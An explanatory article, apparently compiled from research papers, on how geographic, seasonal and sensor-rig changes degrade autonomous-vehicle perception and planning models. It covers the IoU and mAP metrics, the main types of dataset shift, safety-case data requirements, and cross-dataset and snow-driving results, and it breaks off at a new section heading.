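# Geographic, seasonal and sensor-configuration shift between data collection and operation

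## What does it mean for operation to differ from the collected data?

A perception model turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions and sizes of other cars. Self-driving cars, autonomous aircraft and many robots depend on such models. Engineers train them on recordings that people have labelled, each made in a particular place and season with a particular set of sensors. The finished system often operates in a different place, in different weather or with different sensors. Researchers call this change in the data "distribution shift" or "dataset shift", and because of it, accuracy measured on the recordings may not hold in operation.

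Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, studied, for example, what happens when a car detector trained in a German city is used in the United States. The German dataset, KITTI, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, by day and in clear weather, with a single 64-beam lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. The American datasets come from cities such as Phoenix, Miami and Pittsburgh. Most of them include driving at night, some include rain, and their lidars range from one 32-beam unit to five units on the same car. The traffic also differs. The best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, in Germany and the Ford F-series pickup, about 5 metres long, in the United States.

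### What a detector outputs, and how to score it

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence. A 3D box has a centre, a length, a width, a height and a heading. To train the detector, engineers collect images or lidar sweeps, and human annotators draw and label the boxes in each one. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the annotators'. Test data are labelled in the same way but not used in training.

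A predicted box counts as a detection if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose a car is 5 m long, and the detector predicts a box with the right centre, heading, width and height but a length of 4 m. The predicted box lies inside the true one, so IoU is 4/5 = 0.8. Wang and colleagues count a car as detected when IoU exceeds 0.7, so this box passes. If the box is also 1.8 m wide where the car is 2.0 m, and 1.5 m high where the car is 1.9 m, IoU drops to 10.8/19, about 0.57, and the box fails even though its centre and heading are exactly right.

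Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector from 0 to 100. For each class, the calculation ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and computes precision and recall after each box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that match a true object, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. A box that fails the IoU test counts as a false detection, and the true car still counts as missed. A low mAP can therefore come from a detector that overlooks cars or from one that finds them all but misjudges their size.

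Missed, false and misplaced detections are different safety faults. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a stop-sign detector that must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate real ones to within 1.2 metres. They combine these requirements into one threshold, an mAP of 90, and note that the developer must then show that meeting the threshold satisfies each requirement.

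### Domains, and the operational design domain

A domain is the probability distribution p(x, y) that the data come from, where x is an input and y is the right answer to it. The distribution describes how often each input occurs with each right answer. It is determined by place, season, weather and the sensor rig, which is the number, type, position, orientation and field of view of the vehicle's cameras and lidars. The source domain is the one the training data come from, and the target domain is the one the model operates in.

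In-domain accuracy is the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the same domain. It is the natural baseline for measuring how much accuracy a model loses in a new domain, because some domains are harder than others. A 32-beam lidar, for example, puts few points on a distant car, so even a detector trained on data from that lidar would struggle. A fair test of the Karlsruhe detector in Phoenix compares it with a Phoenix-trained detector on the same Phoenix test set.

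The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system's makers intend it to operate, such as roads, regions, weather and light. It differs from the conditions the system actually meets in operation, because it usually lists what may occur but not how often. An ODD of "urban roads, dry, daylight" covers driving in both Karlsruhe and Phoenix, so a car could move from one to the other without leaving its ODD.

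*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the region that the model has learned. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. Failing on the European sign is more serious for a safety argument because the makers have promised that the car will handle it.

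### Three ways for a distribution to change

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of each input given the answer. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) used the two splits to define terms that had been used inconsistently, and their definitions have become standard.

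- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The inputs look different or arrive in different proportions, but the right answer for any given input is what it was.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. The frequencies of the right answers change, while each kind of object looks as it did before.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes. The same input now has another right answer. The strict definition also holds p(x) fixed.

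Label shift still goes by several other names, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift" (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*). Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that is new to the model.

Snow on the road is a clear covariate shift. A car behind falling snow keeps the same length and position, and snow that hides a lane marking does not move the lane. Winter clothing is also covariate shift under the definitions above, because a pedestrian in a thick coat is still a pedestrian. However, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts it in a separate category, semantic shift, because a denoising filter or a backup sensor can help against snow or a faulty camera but not against winter clothing.

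Larger cars are a case of label shift, because the share of 5-metre vehicles rises while a pickup looks the same in either country. But a sensor sees only one side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the hidden dimension from experience, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose the lidar hits only the rear of a vehicle, and the points fit a 4-metre car and a 5-metre pickup equally well. If 80% of such vehicles in the source domain are short, the average length behind those points is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 m. If 70% in the target domain are long, it is 4.7 m. So p(y|x) has changed even though p(x|y) has not, because by Bayes' rule p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y).

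Covariate shift therefore does not describe this case, and a method or guarantee that assumes it rests on a false premise. There would be no conflict if the points determined the length with certainty. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that the two assumptions can hold together when the label is deterministic.

When a model trained on right-hand traffic is used where people drive on the left, the type of shift depends on what the model outputs. For a detector that draws boxes around cars, it is mostly label shift, because oncoming cars appear on the other side and the mix of positions and headings changes. For a model that marks which lane carries oncoming traffic, it is concept shift, because the correct answer for the same picture of an empty two-lane road is reversed.

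The kind of shift caused by lowering the camera also depends on what the model predicts. If the model only draws boxes in the image, the correct box for a given image does not change, so the shift is covariate. If it estimates distance from a single image, the correct distance for a given image depends on the camera's height. On a flat road, a level camera at height h with focal length f (in pixels) sees a point on the ground at distance d f·h/d pixels below the horizon. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.6 m, a tyre 40 pixels below the horizon is 40 m away. With the camera at 1.2 m, a tyre on the same row of pixels is 30 m away. A model that learned the relation at 1.6 m would place the car 10 m too far away.

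### One move, several shifts

The Karlsruhe detector immediately faces most of these changes in Phoenix, where the light is stronger, the lidar is different, vehicles are longer and road markings follow American rules. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where vehicle types, weather and road layout differ. They list this as a cause of covariate shift, which seems too narrow because different vehicles change p(y) and traffic on the other side of the road can change p(y|x).

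In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which both factors of the distribution change. They judged it rarer than the pure types and impossible to solve at the time. This case seems to be the normal one for a vehicle that crosses a border.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that includes both covariate and label shift. In this type, the ratio between target and source probabilities is the product of one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the answer. Dimmer light together with longer cars could plausibly fit that form, but a road marking with a new meaning does not, because reweighting German examples cannot produce a pairing of marking and meaning that never occurred in Germany.

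An engineer also cannot always tell from the new recordings which shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Unlabelled recordings reveal the new p(x), but either shift can produce it. Concept shift can leave unlabelled data completely unchanged. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every cat becoming a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same. The textbook concludes that robust learning is impossible without some assumption about how source and target relate. For a vehicle, that assumption has to come from knowledge of the roads and the sensors.

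### What a safety case asks of the data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts this common definition and gives developers templates for such arguments. The top claim of one template, the data sufficiency argument, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Developers support this claim by showing that the data match the place and equipment of use, cover the expected variation, are accurately labelled and include enough examples of each class. For a pedestrian detector on European roads, the images should show the street furniture of the countries where the car will drive.

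Test data must represent operation because a test score is an average over examples, and as their number grows, it approaches the model's true average on the distribution they came from. The safety case depends on the average over the target domain. The two averages are the same if the labelled examples and the later inputs are independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that González and colleagues describe as fundamental to most machine learning. That assumption is false after a move from Karlsruhe to Phoenix. Another 10,000 German test scenes would give a more precise estimate of the German average without changing the difference between that average and the American one.

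The worked example of Paterson and colleagues shows how weak the link between collected data and operation can be. Their traffic-sign detector is for a car on UK roads, but its images come from Germany and from a different camera. The justification is that the two cameras have comparable characteristics and the same resolution, and that the developers remove images with signs irrelevant to the UK. This rationale is stated openly, as the method requires, but it remains an assertion until someone tests the detector on British roads with the British car's camera. Removing the irrelevant signs also doesn't change which side of the road the remaining signs are on.

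### Training data and test evidence

Training data shape the model, and developers can choose them freely. They can borrow recordings from other vehicles, balance the classes or fill gaps with simulation. Under AMLAS, they should justify those choices, but the model's performance is what ultimately counts. Test data provide the evidence of that performance, and their value depends on where they came from and who has seen them. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data, which are used for the final check, hidden from the developers, because someone who knows a failing example can always find a model that gets that example right but still has the wider weakness. Developers use a separate internal test set to compare candidate models.

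Paterson and colleagues add that verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic situations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Over-representing these situations helps find failures, but it makes the average score a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary driving, which also depends on how often fog and hidden signs occur in the target domain.

When a system moves to a new location, recordings from the old one can still be useful for training but useless for testing. German data may well train a model that works in Phoenix, but no amount of German test data can show that it does. A thousand labelled scenes from Phoenix could be used for either purpose, though any scene used for training can no longer be used for testing. Unlabelled recordings from Phoenix are much cheaper and may help to adjust the model, but they lack the labels needed to score it.

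## How much accuracy is lost in a new city or country?

Measured by average precision, the usual metric for 3D detection, the Karlsruhe detector loses more than four fifths of its accuracy in the United States. In 2020, Wang and colleagues ran it on scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View, and it scored 12.3 out of 100. A detector of the same type trained on Waymo's data scored 67.9 on those scenes. Most of the difference arose because the cars in the American data are bigger.

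### Five datasets, tested against each other

Wang and colleagues used five public datasets: KITTI, Waymo, Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and Lyft (Palo Alto). They converted all of them to KITTI's format and cut the larger ones down. The four newer datasets then had roughly 11,000 to 13,000 training scenes each, while KITTI had 3,712. The detector was PointRCNN, which uses lidar points and no images. It first proposes rough boxes around groups of points that may be objects, then refines each box. The researchers trained one copy on each dataset and tested every copy on all five.

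The table gives 3D average precision for cars at an IoU of 0.7. It covers the "moderate" cases, meaning cars within 70 metres that are at most partly hidden. In-domain scores are in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | **68.9** | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | **44.2** | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | **21.2** | 25.0 | 30.8 |
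| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | **65.5** | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | **67.9** |

The fair comparison is down a column, between detectors tested on the same scenes. Comparing along a row can mislead badly. On Waymo, the nuScenes detector scored 30.8 and a Waymo-trained detector scored 67.9, a loss of 37 points. The nuScenes detector still scored higher on Waymo than the 21.2 it scored on nuScenes, because Waymo's test scenes are easier, with more than ten times as many laser points on each car.

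The loss between KITTI and Waymo is about the same in both directions, so KITTI's small training set can't be the main reason for it. Detectors moved between Lyft and Waymo, both recorded at least partly in California, lost only 12 to 15 points. But the loss can be larger even within the United States, where the Argoverse detector lost 33 points on Waymo.

### Found, but with the wrong size

To tell missed cars from badly fitted boxes, Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold when testing on KITTI. The scores of detectors trained outside Germany rose immediately. Below a threshold of about 0.4, these detectors did about as well as the KITTI-trained one, which shows that they had found the cars but fitted the boxes badly.

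To isolate the effect of box size, the researchers took every detection that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2, kept its position and heading, and gave it the car's true length, width and height. This raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo from 12.3 to 63.0. The in-domain detector had scored 67.9, and the supplement by Wang and colleagues reports that true sizes raise that to 74.4. When both detectors are given true sizes, about 11 points of the original 56-point gap remain, and size accounts for the rest.

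The average car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high in KITTI, and 4.80 m, 2.11 m and 1.79 m in Waymo. If a detector centres a KITTI-sized box perfectly on the average Waymo car, the IoU is 9.64/18.13, or 0.53, and the detection fails. A box of Lyft's average size would score 0.85 and pass, which fits the much smaller loss between Waymo and Lyft.

The hidden side of the car may be only part of the reason detectors keep predicting the sizes of the cars they were trained on. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, repeated the cross-test with newer detectors and measured the error in each dimension separately. They found similar absolute errors in width and length, so the error in width was proportionally larger, even though a car's width usually faces the sensor and catches more points. They conclude that the detectors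 reproduce the sizes of their training cars even where the points show something else. If so, a denser lidar would not necessarily help.

Newer designs also lost much of their accuracy. When moved from Waymo to KITTI, PV-RCNN scored 18.9, compared with 70.5 in-domain, and the transformer-based TransFusion scored 26.9, compared with 59.6.

For some pairs of datasets, the loss almost disappears when the boxes are scored from above, as rectangles on the road. On clearly visible cars within 30 metres in Lyft, the nuScenes detector scored 89.0 by this measure, against 90.2 for Lyft's own detector. In 3D, where the box's height and vertical position must also be right, it scored 38.2 against 87.3 on the same cars. The score from above is arguably the relevant one for a vehicle that plans its path on a flat map. The loss is still large for the Karlsruhe detector, which scored only 43.9 from above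 on Waymo's moderate cases, against 85.9.

### Two cheap repairs

If differences in car size cause the loss of accuracy, knowing the average size of local cars should help. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference in average car size between datasets, which for KITTI and Waymo is 91 cm in length, 49 cm in width and 26 cm in height. They enlarged every labelled box in the German training scenes by that difference, stretched the lidar points inside to match, and trained the detector a little further on the altered scenes. They also tried training it further on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset, without the resizing.

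| KITTI detector tested on | Unrepaired | Average size matched | Ten labelled scenes | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| nuScenes | 8.3 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Lyft | 33.7 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | 12.3 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |

Either repair recovers most of the loss on Waymo but still leaves the detector more than 12 points short. Adding the size difference to the finished boxes is even simpler, but it barely changed the Waymo score (13.1) and made the Argoverse score much worse. The detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat in response to the bigger cars, so adding the full difference made them too large.

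Matching the average size doesn't require labelled scenes from the new place if the sizes come from another source. Wang and colleagues tried car sales records and got slightly worse results than with the datasets' own averages. Matching sizes helped less when both datasets were American, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### How much of the loss is geographic?

The 56-point loss is not purely geographic, because the lidars, weather and hours of recording also changed, and KITTI dates from 2011.

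Some of the loss comes from concept shift between the datasets' labelling rules, which a vehicle doesn't encounter when it crosses a border. Waymo's annotators label all kinds of vehicles as cars, and a Ford F-series pickup is a car in Argoverse but sometimes a truck in nuScenes. In sales records, American cars are 75 cm longer than German ones, close to the 78 cm difference in the datasets, but only 14 cm wider, compared with 37 cm in the datasets. The extra width is probably due partly to how annotators drew the boxes and what they counted as a car.

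Differences between lidars also affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested PIXOR, a detector that divides the space around the car into small cells. When trained on Waymo and scored in bird's-eye view on KITTI, it reached 10.0, which rose to 23.8 when they resampled the point clouds to a common number of points. When it was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, the same resampling lowered the score from 23.4 to 14.8. Point density clearly has an effect, but evening it out does not reliably improve accuracy.

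Differences in the dimensions of cars' bounding boxes caused more of the accuracy loss than differences in the lidar points on the cars, even though the points differed more visibly between datasets. A classifier that saw only the points on a car identified its dataset at least 97% of the time. A classifier that saw only the box dimensions identified KITTI's cars fairly well but confused the other four datasets.

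A cleaner test keeps the sensors fixed and changes the city. The nuScenes dataset allows this because its recordings from Boston and Singapore use a six-camera rig, as *SV-WAM* (2026) describes. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained camera-based models on the Singapore scenes and tested them in Boston. The detector reached an mAP of 10.2, against 16.5 for one trained on both cities. The gap was larger for a model that draws an overhead map of the scene, which reached an average IoU of 43.5, against 76.0. The comparison models had more than twice as much training data, which may have included the same Boston streets, so the change of city accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

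*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results in the opposite direction for SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images. After training on Boston alone, its planned path deviated from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. There is no Singapore-trained planner to compare with, so harder streets could explain some of these increases. The collision rate in Holland Village was five times the rate in Queenstown, although both are in Singapore and have traffic on the same side.

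### Where the shift sits inside a planner

Some researchers use vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, to plan a vehicle's path by writing out its next positions as numbers. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three small models trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. Their average error over the next three seconds rose from about 2 m to between 4.5 and 5.0 m. The paper's introduction gives a rise from 0.15 m to 1.13 m, which doesn't match the main results. The main results average five training runs and are the better guide.

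In the usual set-up, the planner receives camera images, along with its speed and the distance to the car in front as text. When Cui and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey, the error changed by less than 1%. The look of a new city can't harm a planner that relies so little on images, so a transfer test would not measure its vision at all. Before testing transfer, the researchers therefore removed the numbers from the text and supplied three consecutive images instead. Grey images then raised the error on nuScenes by 287% to 442%.

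They then searched for the layers in which the change of city affects the output:

1. Pair a Singapore scene with a Boston scene that has a similar speed, following distance and speed of the car in front.
2. Run the planner on both and record its internal values at every layer.
3. Run the Singapore scene again, but at one layer overwrite the values belonging to the image, or those belonging to the text, with the values from Boston.
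4. Let the computation finish and measure how far the planned path has moved.

They averaged the movement over 100 pairs. In two of the models, the image values mattered most in the first two to four layers, the text values mattered in the next seven or eight, and the remaining layers hardly mattered. In the third model, the image values mattered most in 25 of 26 layers, which they attribute to the way its attention mechanism handles images. The pattern was nearly the same for a move from Pittsburgh to Miami, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the pair of cities. A simple classifier could identify the city from the internal values at every layer with over 95% accuracy so, as with the lidar points, the domain was recognisable even where it did little damage.

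The method matches scenes on three numbers that don't capture the shape of the road, so some of the movement presumably comes from swapping in a different scene and would also appear between two Boston scenes. Knowing the layers didn't help much either, since repairs aimed at them using unlabelled Singapore images only lowered one model's error from 4.51 m to 4.25 m.

Two further results show that transfer figures can mislead. In the reverse direction, from Singapore to Boston, the error grew by only 0.6 to 1.0 m. But those planners had far less training data and were already off by more than 3 m in Singapore, so they had less accuracy to lose. In one Miami scene, the unadapted planner sent the car 15 m sideways when it should have driven 27 m forward. This happened because nuScenes and Argoverse name their axes differently, which would have caused the same error in any city.

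### Unseen countries and the other side of the road

Results from two or three cities are weak evidence about borders in general. For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of driving videos from YouTube and Bilibili, covering 63 countries and regions. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and a group of other countries, with 100,000 samples each. They don't report the same model's score on new Chinese scenes, so the closest available baseline is a model of the same type that they trained and tested on a mixture of regions.

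| Score out of 100 | Mixed regions | Trained on China, tested on four unseen regions |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene and its risk | 89.2 | 85.4 to 87.4 |
| Identifying and locating road users | 74.5 | 73.7 to 75.8 |
| Choosing the driving action | 29.5 | 11.7 to 12.8 |
| Motion planning overall | 51.2 | 57.4 to 63.4 |

Wang, Chu and colleagues conclude that scene description transfers well and planning suffers most. The score for choosing an action supports them, since it drops by more than half. GPT-5, which was not trained on this dataset, scored 22.4 on the mixed test. The overall planning score, in the last row, points the other way. It also counts how close the predicted path is to the real one, and on that the Chinese-trained model did better abroad than the mixed model did on its own test. The test scenes differ, so neither row strictly measures a loss. The results support only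 the narrower conclusion that choosing an action depends more on local traffic than predicting the next few metres does.

The strong result for description is partly due to the task, since conditions such as rain and darkness mean the same thing from one city to another. A larger model wrote the reference descriptions to a fixed pattern of weather, time of day, road type, number of lanes, presence of a junction, and risk level.

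Wang, Chu and colleagues also trained a model only on countries that drive on the right and tested it where people drive on the left. It scored 89.2 for description and 75.1 for locating road users, almost the same as the mixed model, but they report that planning was again affected more. This is unsurprising, because changing sides is a concept shift for choosing a lane but not for detecting cars.

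### What one developer reports

Companies that operate such systems publish much less, and usually don't say what they measured. Wayve, a London company that develops driving software based on one large learned model, is a partial exception. All of its figures below come from the company itself.

Wayve took its driving model from Britain to the United States, where people drive on the other side of the road. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance lagged at first, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after 500 hours. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes the result as "approaching UK-equivalent performance" after eight weeks of data collection, while UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) describes performance in the two countries as equivalent.

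None of these reports defines "performance". If the factor of 40 counts from the first American test and the model ended near its British level, then it began in America at about one fortieth of that level. If performance meant, say, the distance between interventions by the safety driver, the car would at first have needed help about 40 times as often as in Britain. Wayve presents the episode as a success of rapid adaptation, which it may well be, but it also implies a very large initial loss for a model that its makers intended to generalise.

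ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that early results in Germany, after the model had trained on data from several countries, were three times as good as in the first American tests. By then, the model had presumably also learned to drive on the right. Wayve adds that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone.

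A little outside evidence suggests that training on mixed data helps. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained models to assign a surprise score to driving scenes without labels, and tested them on scenes from Miami and Austin. Training on 63,000 scenes from two datasets combined gave an average surprise of 0.228. Training on the same number of scenes from one of the datasets, which covers Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, gave 0.273, and training on 200,000 scenes from the other gave 0.264. This is weak support for a claim about accuracy, because lower surprise is not the same as finding more pedestrians.

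Wayve has since claimed, in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), that a single model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, puts the total at more than 500 cities and says that the training data span over 70 countries. It calls the driving "zero-shot", which it defines as without fine-tuning for the particular city, so a city can count even if the training data include recordings from it. Without a failure rate for each city and a comparison with cities that the training data cover well, readers can't tell from these counts how much accuracy the model lost.

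## How much is lost in a new season or climate?

Snow can put a car in a new domain even if it never leaves its home town. Estimates of the resulting performance loss vary widely. In one closely matched comparison, snowy weather lowered a lidar-based car detector's average precision by about 3 points. In another trial, camera-based steering models trained on Estonian roads between spring and autumn left the road immediately in winter. Much of the difference depends on what else changed along with the weather and which features of the scene the model relied on.

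### What changes physically

Snow hides lane markings and kerbs, and ploughs pile it up at the roadside, which moves the visible edge of the road. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same routes in a Quebec forest for a year, and the roadside snowbanks there often exceeded three metres. Leaves fall in autumn, and in summer plants grow in front of the sensors. The sun is also lower in winter. In Karlsruhe, it reaches about 64° above the horizon at noon in late June but less than 18° in late December. At noon, a car 1.5 m high therefore casts a shadow almost 5 m long in December, compared with 0.7 m in June, and the sun shines into the cameras more often in winter.

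A snowflake can reflect a lidar's laser pulse early, which creates a false point in mid-air. Snowflakes also weaken the light that gets past them, so objects behind them return fewer and fainter points. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) calls these effects backscattering and attenuation. Snow can also build up on the sensor itself, as the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) illustrates.

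A film of water acts partly like a mirror, so a pulse that hits a wet road at a shallow angle mostly bounces onwards and the road returns fewer points. Snow, by contrast, scatters light in all directions. A snow-covered car can therefore return more points than one with clean, shiny paint, according to Yang and Bos (2026) in *Beyond the Snowflakes*.

### Driving on snow after training without it

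*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies of seasonal change in which the models steered a real car. Each model was a small neural network that turned a single image into a steering angle. It was trained to imitate human drivers on about 460 km of Estonian rally tracks, mostly narrow gravel roads, recorded between May and October 2021. Some models used camera images, and others used lidar images, in which each pixel holds the distance, the strength of the returned pulse and the ambient infrared light.

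The test route was a 4.3 km stretch that the models had not seen in training, driven in both directions at 80% of a human driver's speed. A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed to be in danger, and the researchers measured the average distance between these interventions.

| Lidar model | November, no snow | Winter, snow on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,221 m | 425 m |
| Second | 4,233 m | 364 m |
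| Third | 2,811 m | 226 m |

The models needed 19 to 34 interventions each in winter, far more than ordinary variation between runs would explain. The November figures are rough, though, because the second model needed two interventions on one day and none on the next. There was no winter-trained model for comparison, so some of the loss may come from snowy roads being harder for any model.

In winter, the lidar models drove reasonably well through forest but failed to stay on the road between open fields. This is likely because they steered mainly by how strongly the ground reflected the laser, which snow changes. In November, a model given only the strength of the returned pulses averaged 4,223 m per intervention, while one given only distances averaged 76 m.

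The camera models steered off the road at once in winter, but Tampuu and colleagues report that a missing software parameter had swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images. They do not expect that correct colours would have changed the result much, and there is some evidence for this. In November, the three standard camera models drove 665 to 744 m per intervention with the same swapped colours, so the swap alone does not send the car straight off the road. Snow is also nearly white and looks much the same with red and blue exchanged. But the researchers never tested the camera models on snow with the correct colours, so the trial doesn't reliably measure how much snow worsens their driving.

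### Five factors, changed alone and together

In a real winter, light, weather and road surface all change together. A simulator can separate them, at least in principle. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, described each driving environment by five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
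- other road users: cars or animals

They trained driving models in one environment, such as a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, and tested them in environments that differed from it in up to three factors. The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that redraws the camera view from recorded real drives as the simulated car moves. The tests were "closed-loop", meaning the model's steering determined what it saw next. The table gives average losses relative to performance in the training environment.

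| What changed | Average loss (%) |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31 |
| Day to night | 31 |
| Night to day | 67 |
| Dry to rain | 7 |
| Cars to animals | 10 |
| Summer to autumn | 10 |
| Summer to spring | 15 |
| Autumn to spring | 85 |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 29 |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 69 |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81 |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 83 |
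| Rural to urban, spring to summer, day to night | 73 |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22 |

The losses are not additive. The city and the night each cause a 31% loss, but together they cause a 29% loss. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. A change of season combined with nightfall can cause a far larger loss than the separate figures would suggest. A safety case that tests each factor separately could therefore miss the worst strata.

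Differences between the training sets, rather than between the seasons, plausibly explain some of the seasonal losses. The loss was 85% from autumn to spring, but 15% or less from summer to either of them. The only autumn-trained model that the paper describes was trained on a single recorded drive. The spring-trained model was trained on five, but did worse than summer and winter models trained on the same number. The losses near 80% all start from spring or autumn, so they may reflect weak models more than a particular danger in combining a change of season with darkness. When summer changed to winter with snow and one further factor, the loss was only about 25%.

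### Pretrained features

Mallak and Maalouf got the largest improvement by replacing the driving model's raw image input with features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large vision models already trained on huge collections of general images. They kept these models frozen and trained only a small network on top of them to drive. The table gives average success when all the driving models were trained in the same summer environment.

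| Input and driving network | One factor changed | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image, convolutional network | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Raw image, vision transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| DINO features, vision transformer | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| CLIP features, vision transformer | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| BLIP-2 features, vision transformer | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

With three factors changed, all the models with pretrained features stayed above 85%, while those without fell below 50%. The pretraining data presumably included snow, darkness and cities, so the environment was new only to the small network on top. Scores rise again when the number of changed factors goes from two to three because each column averages over a different set of environments.

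The best features, from BLIP-2, were too slow for driving. They took about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 m. The vision transformer alone took 17 milliseconds. With DINO features it took about 40 milliseconds, which is much more practical than BLIP-2.

With BLIP-2 features, the summer-trained model succeeded in 99.1% of runs in winter snow by day, so the change of season barely lowered its success rate. In the city in summer, it succeeded in only 60.6% of runs by day but 84.8% at night. Darkness is unlikely to make city driving easier, and VISTA relies on recorded drives, so the day and night runs probably also differed in the roads and bends that the car had to follow. That would weaken any comparison between single environments.

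Success also meant little more than staying on course for the length of a run, which was at most 200 steps at 30 per second, or just under seven seconds. If failures occurred at a constant rate, 99.1% success would mean one failure about every 12 minutes.

### Does training in winter help?

Mallak and Maalouf also compared vision transformers trained on raw images from five drives each, in summer, in spring or in winter snow.

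| Trained on | One factor changed | Two | Three | All test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry | 65.5 | 50.0 | 36.3 | 52.4 |
| Spring, dry | 77.0 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 45.4 |
| Winter, snow | 98.0 | 49.1 | 40.5 | 50.9 |

They conclude that winter training gives the best protection against a single change. However, only one of the test environments they list for the BLIP-2 model is a single change away from daytime winter snow, and that change replaces the cars with animals. For a summer-trained model, the single changes include the city and the night, which were the hardest. If the winter model was tested on the same list, its 98% comes from a much easier test. Its fall to 49% at the second change fits this explanation. The overall averages are a fairer comparison, and they were slightly worse for winter training than for summer training.

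The season of the training data mattered as much as the quantity, though. The paper reports a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 drives instead of five, but the five were in spring and the 14 in summer. Training on five summer drives instead of five spring drives already added 7 points, which leaves about 5 points for the extra data.

### Real snow and car detectors

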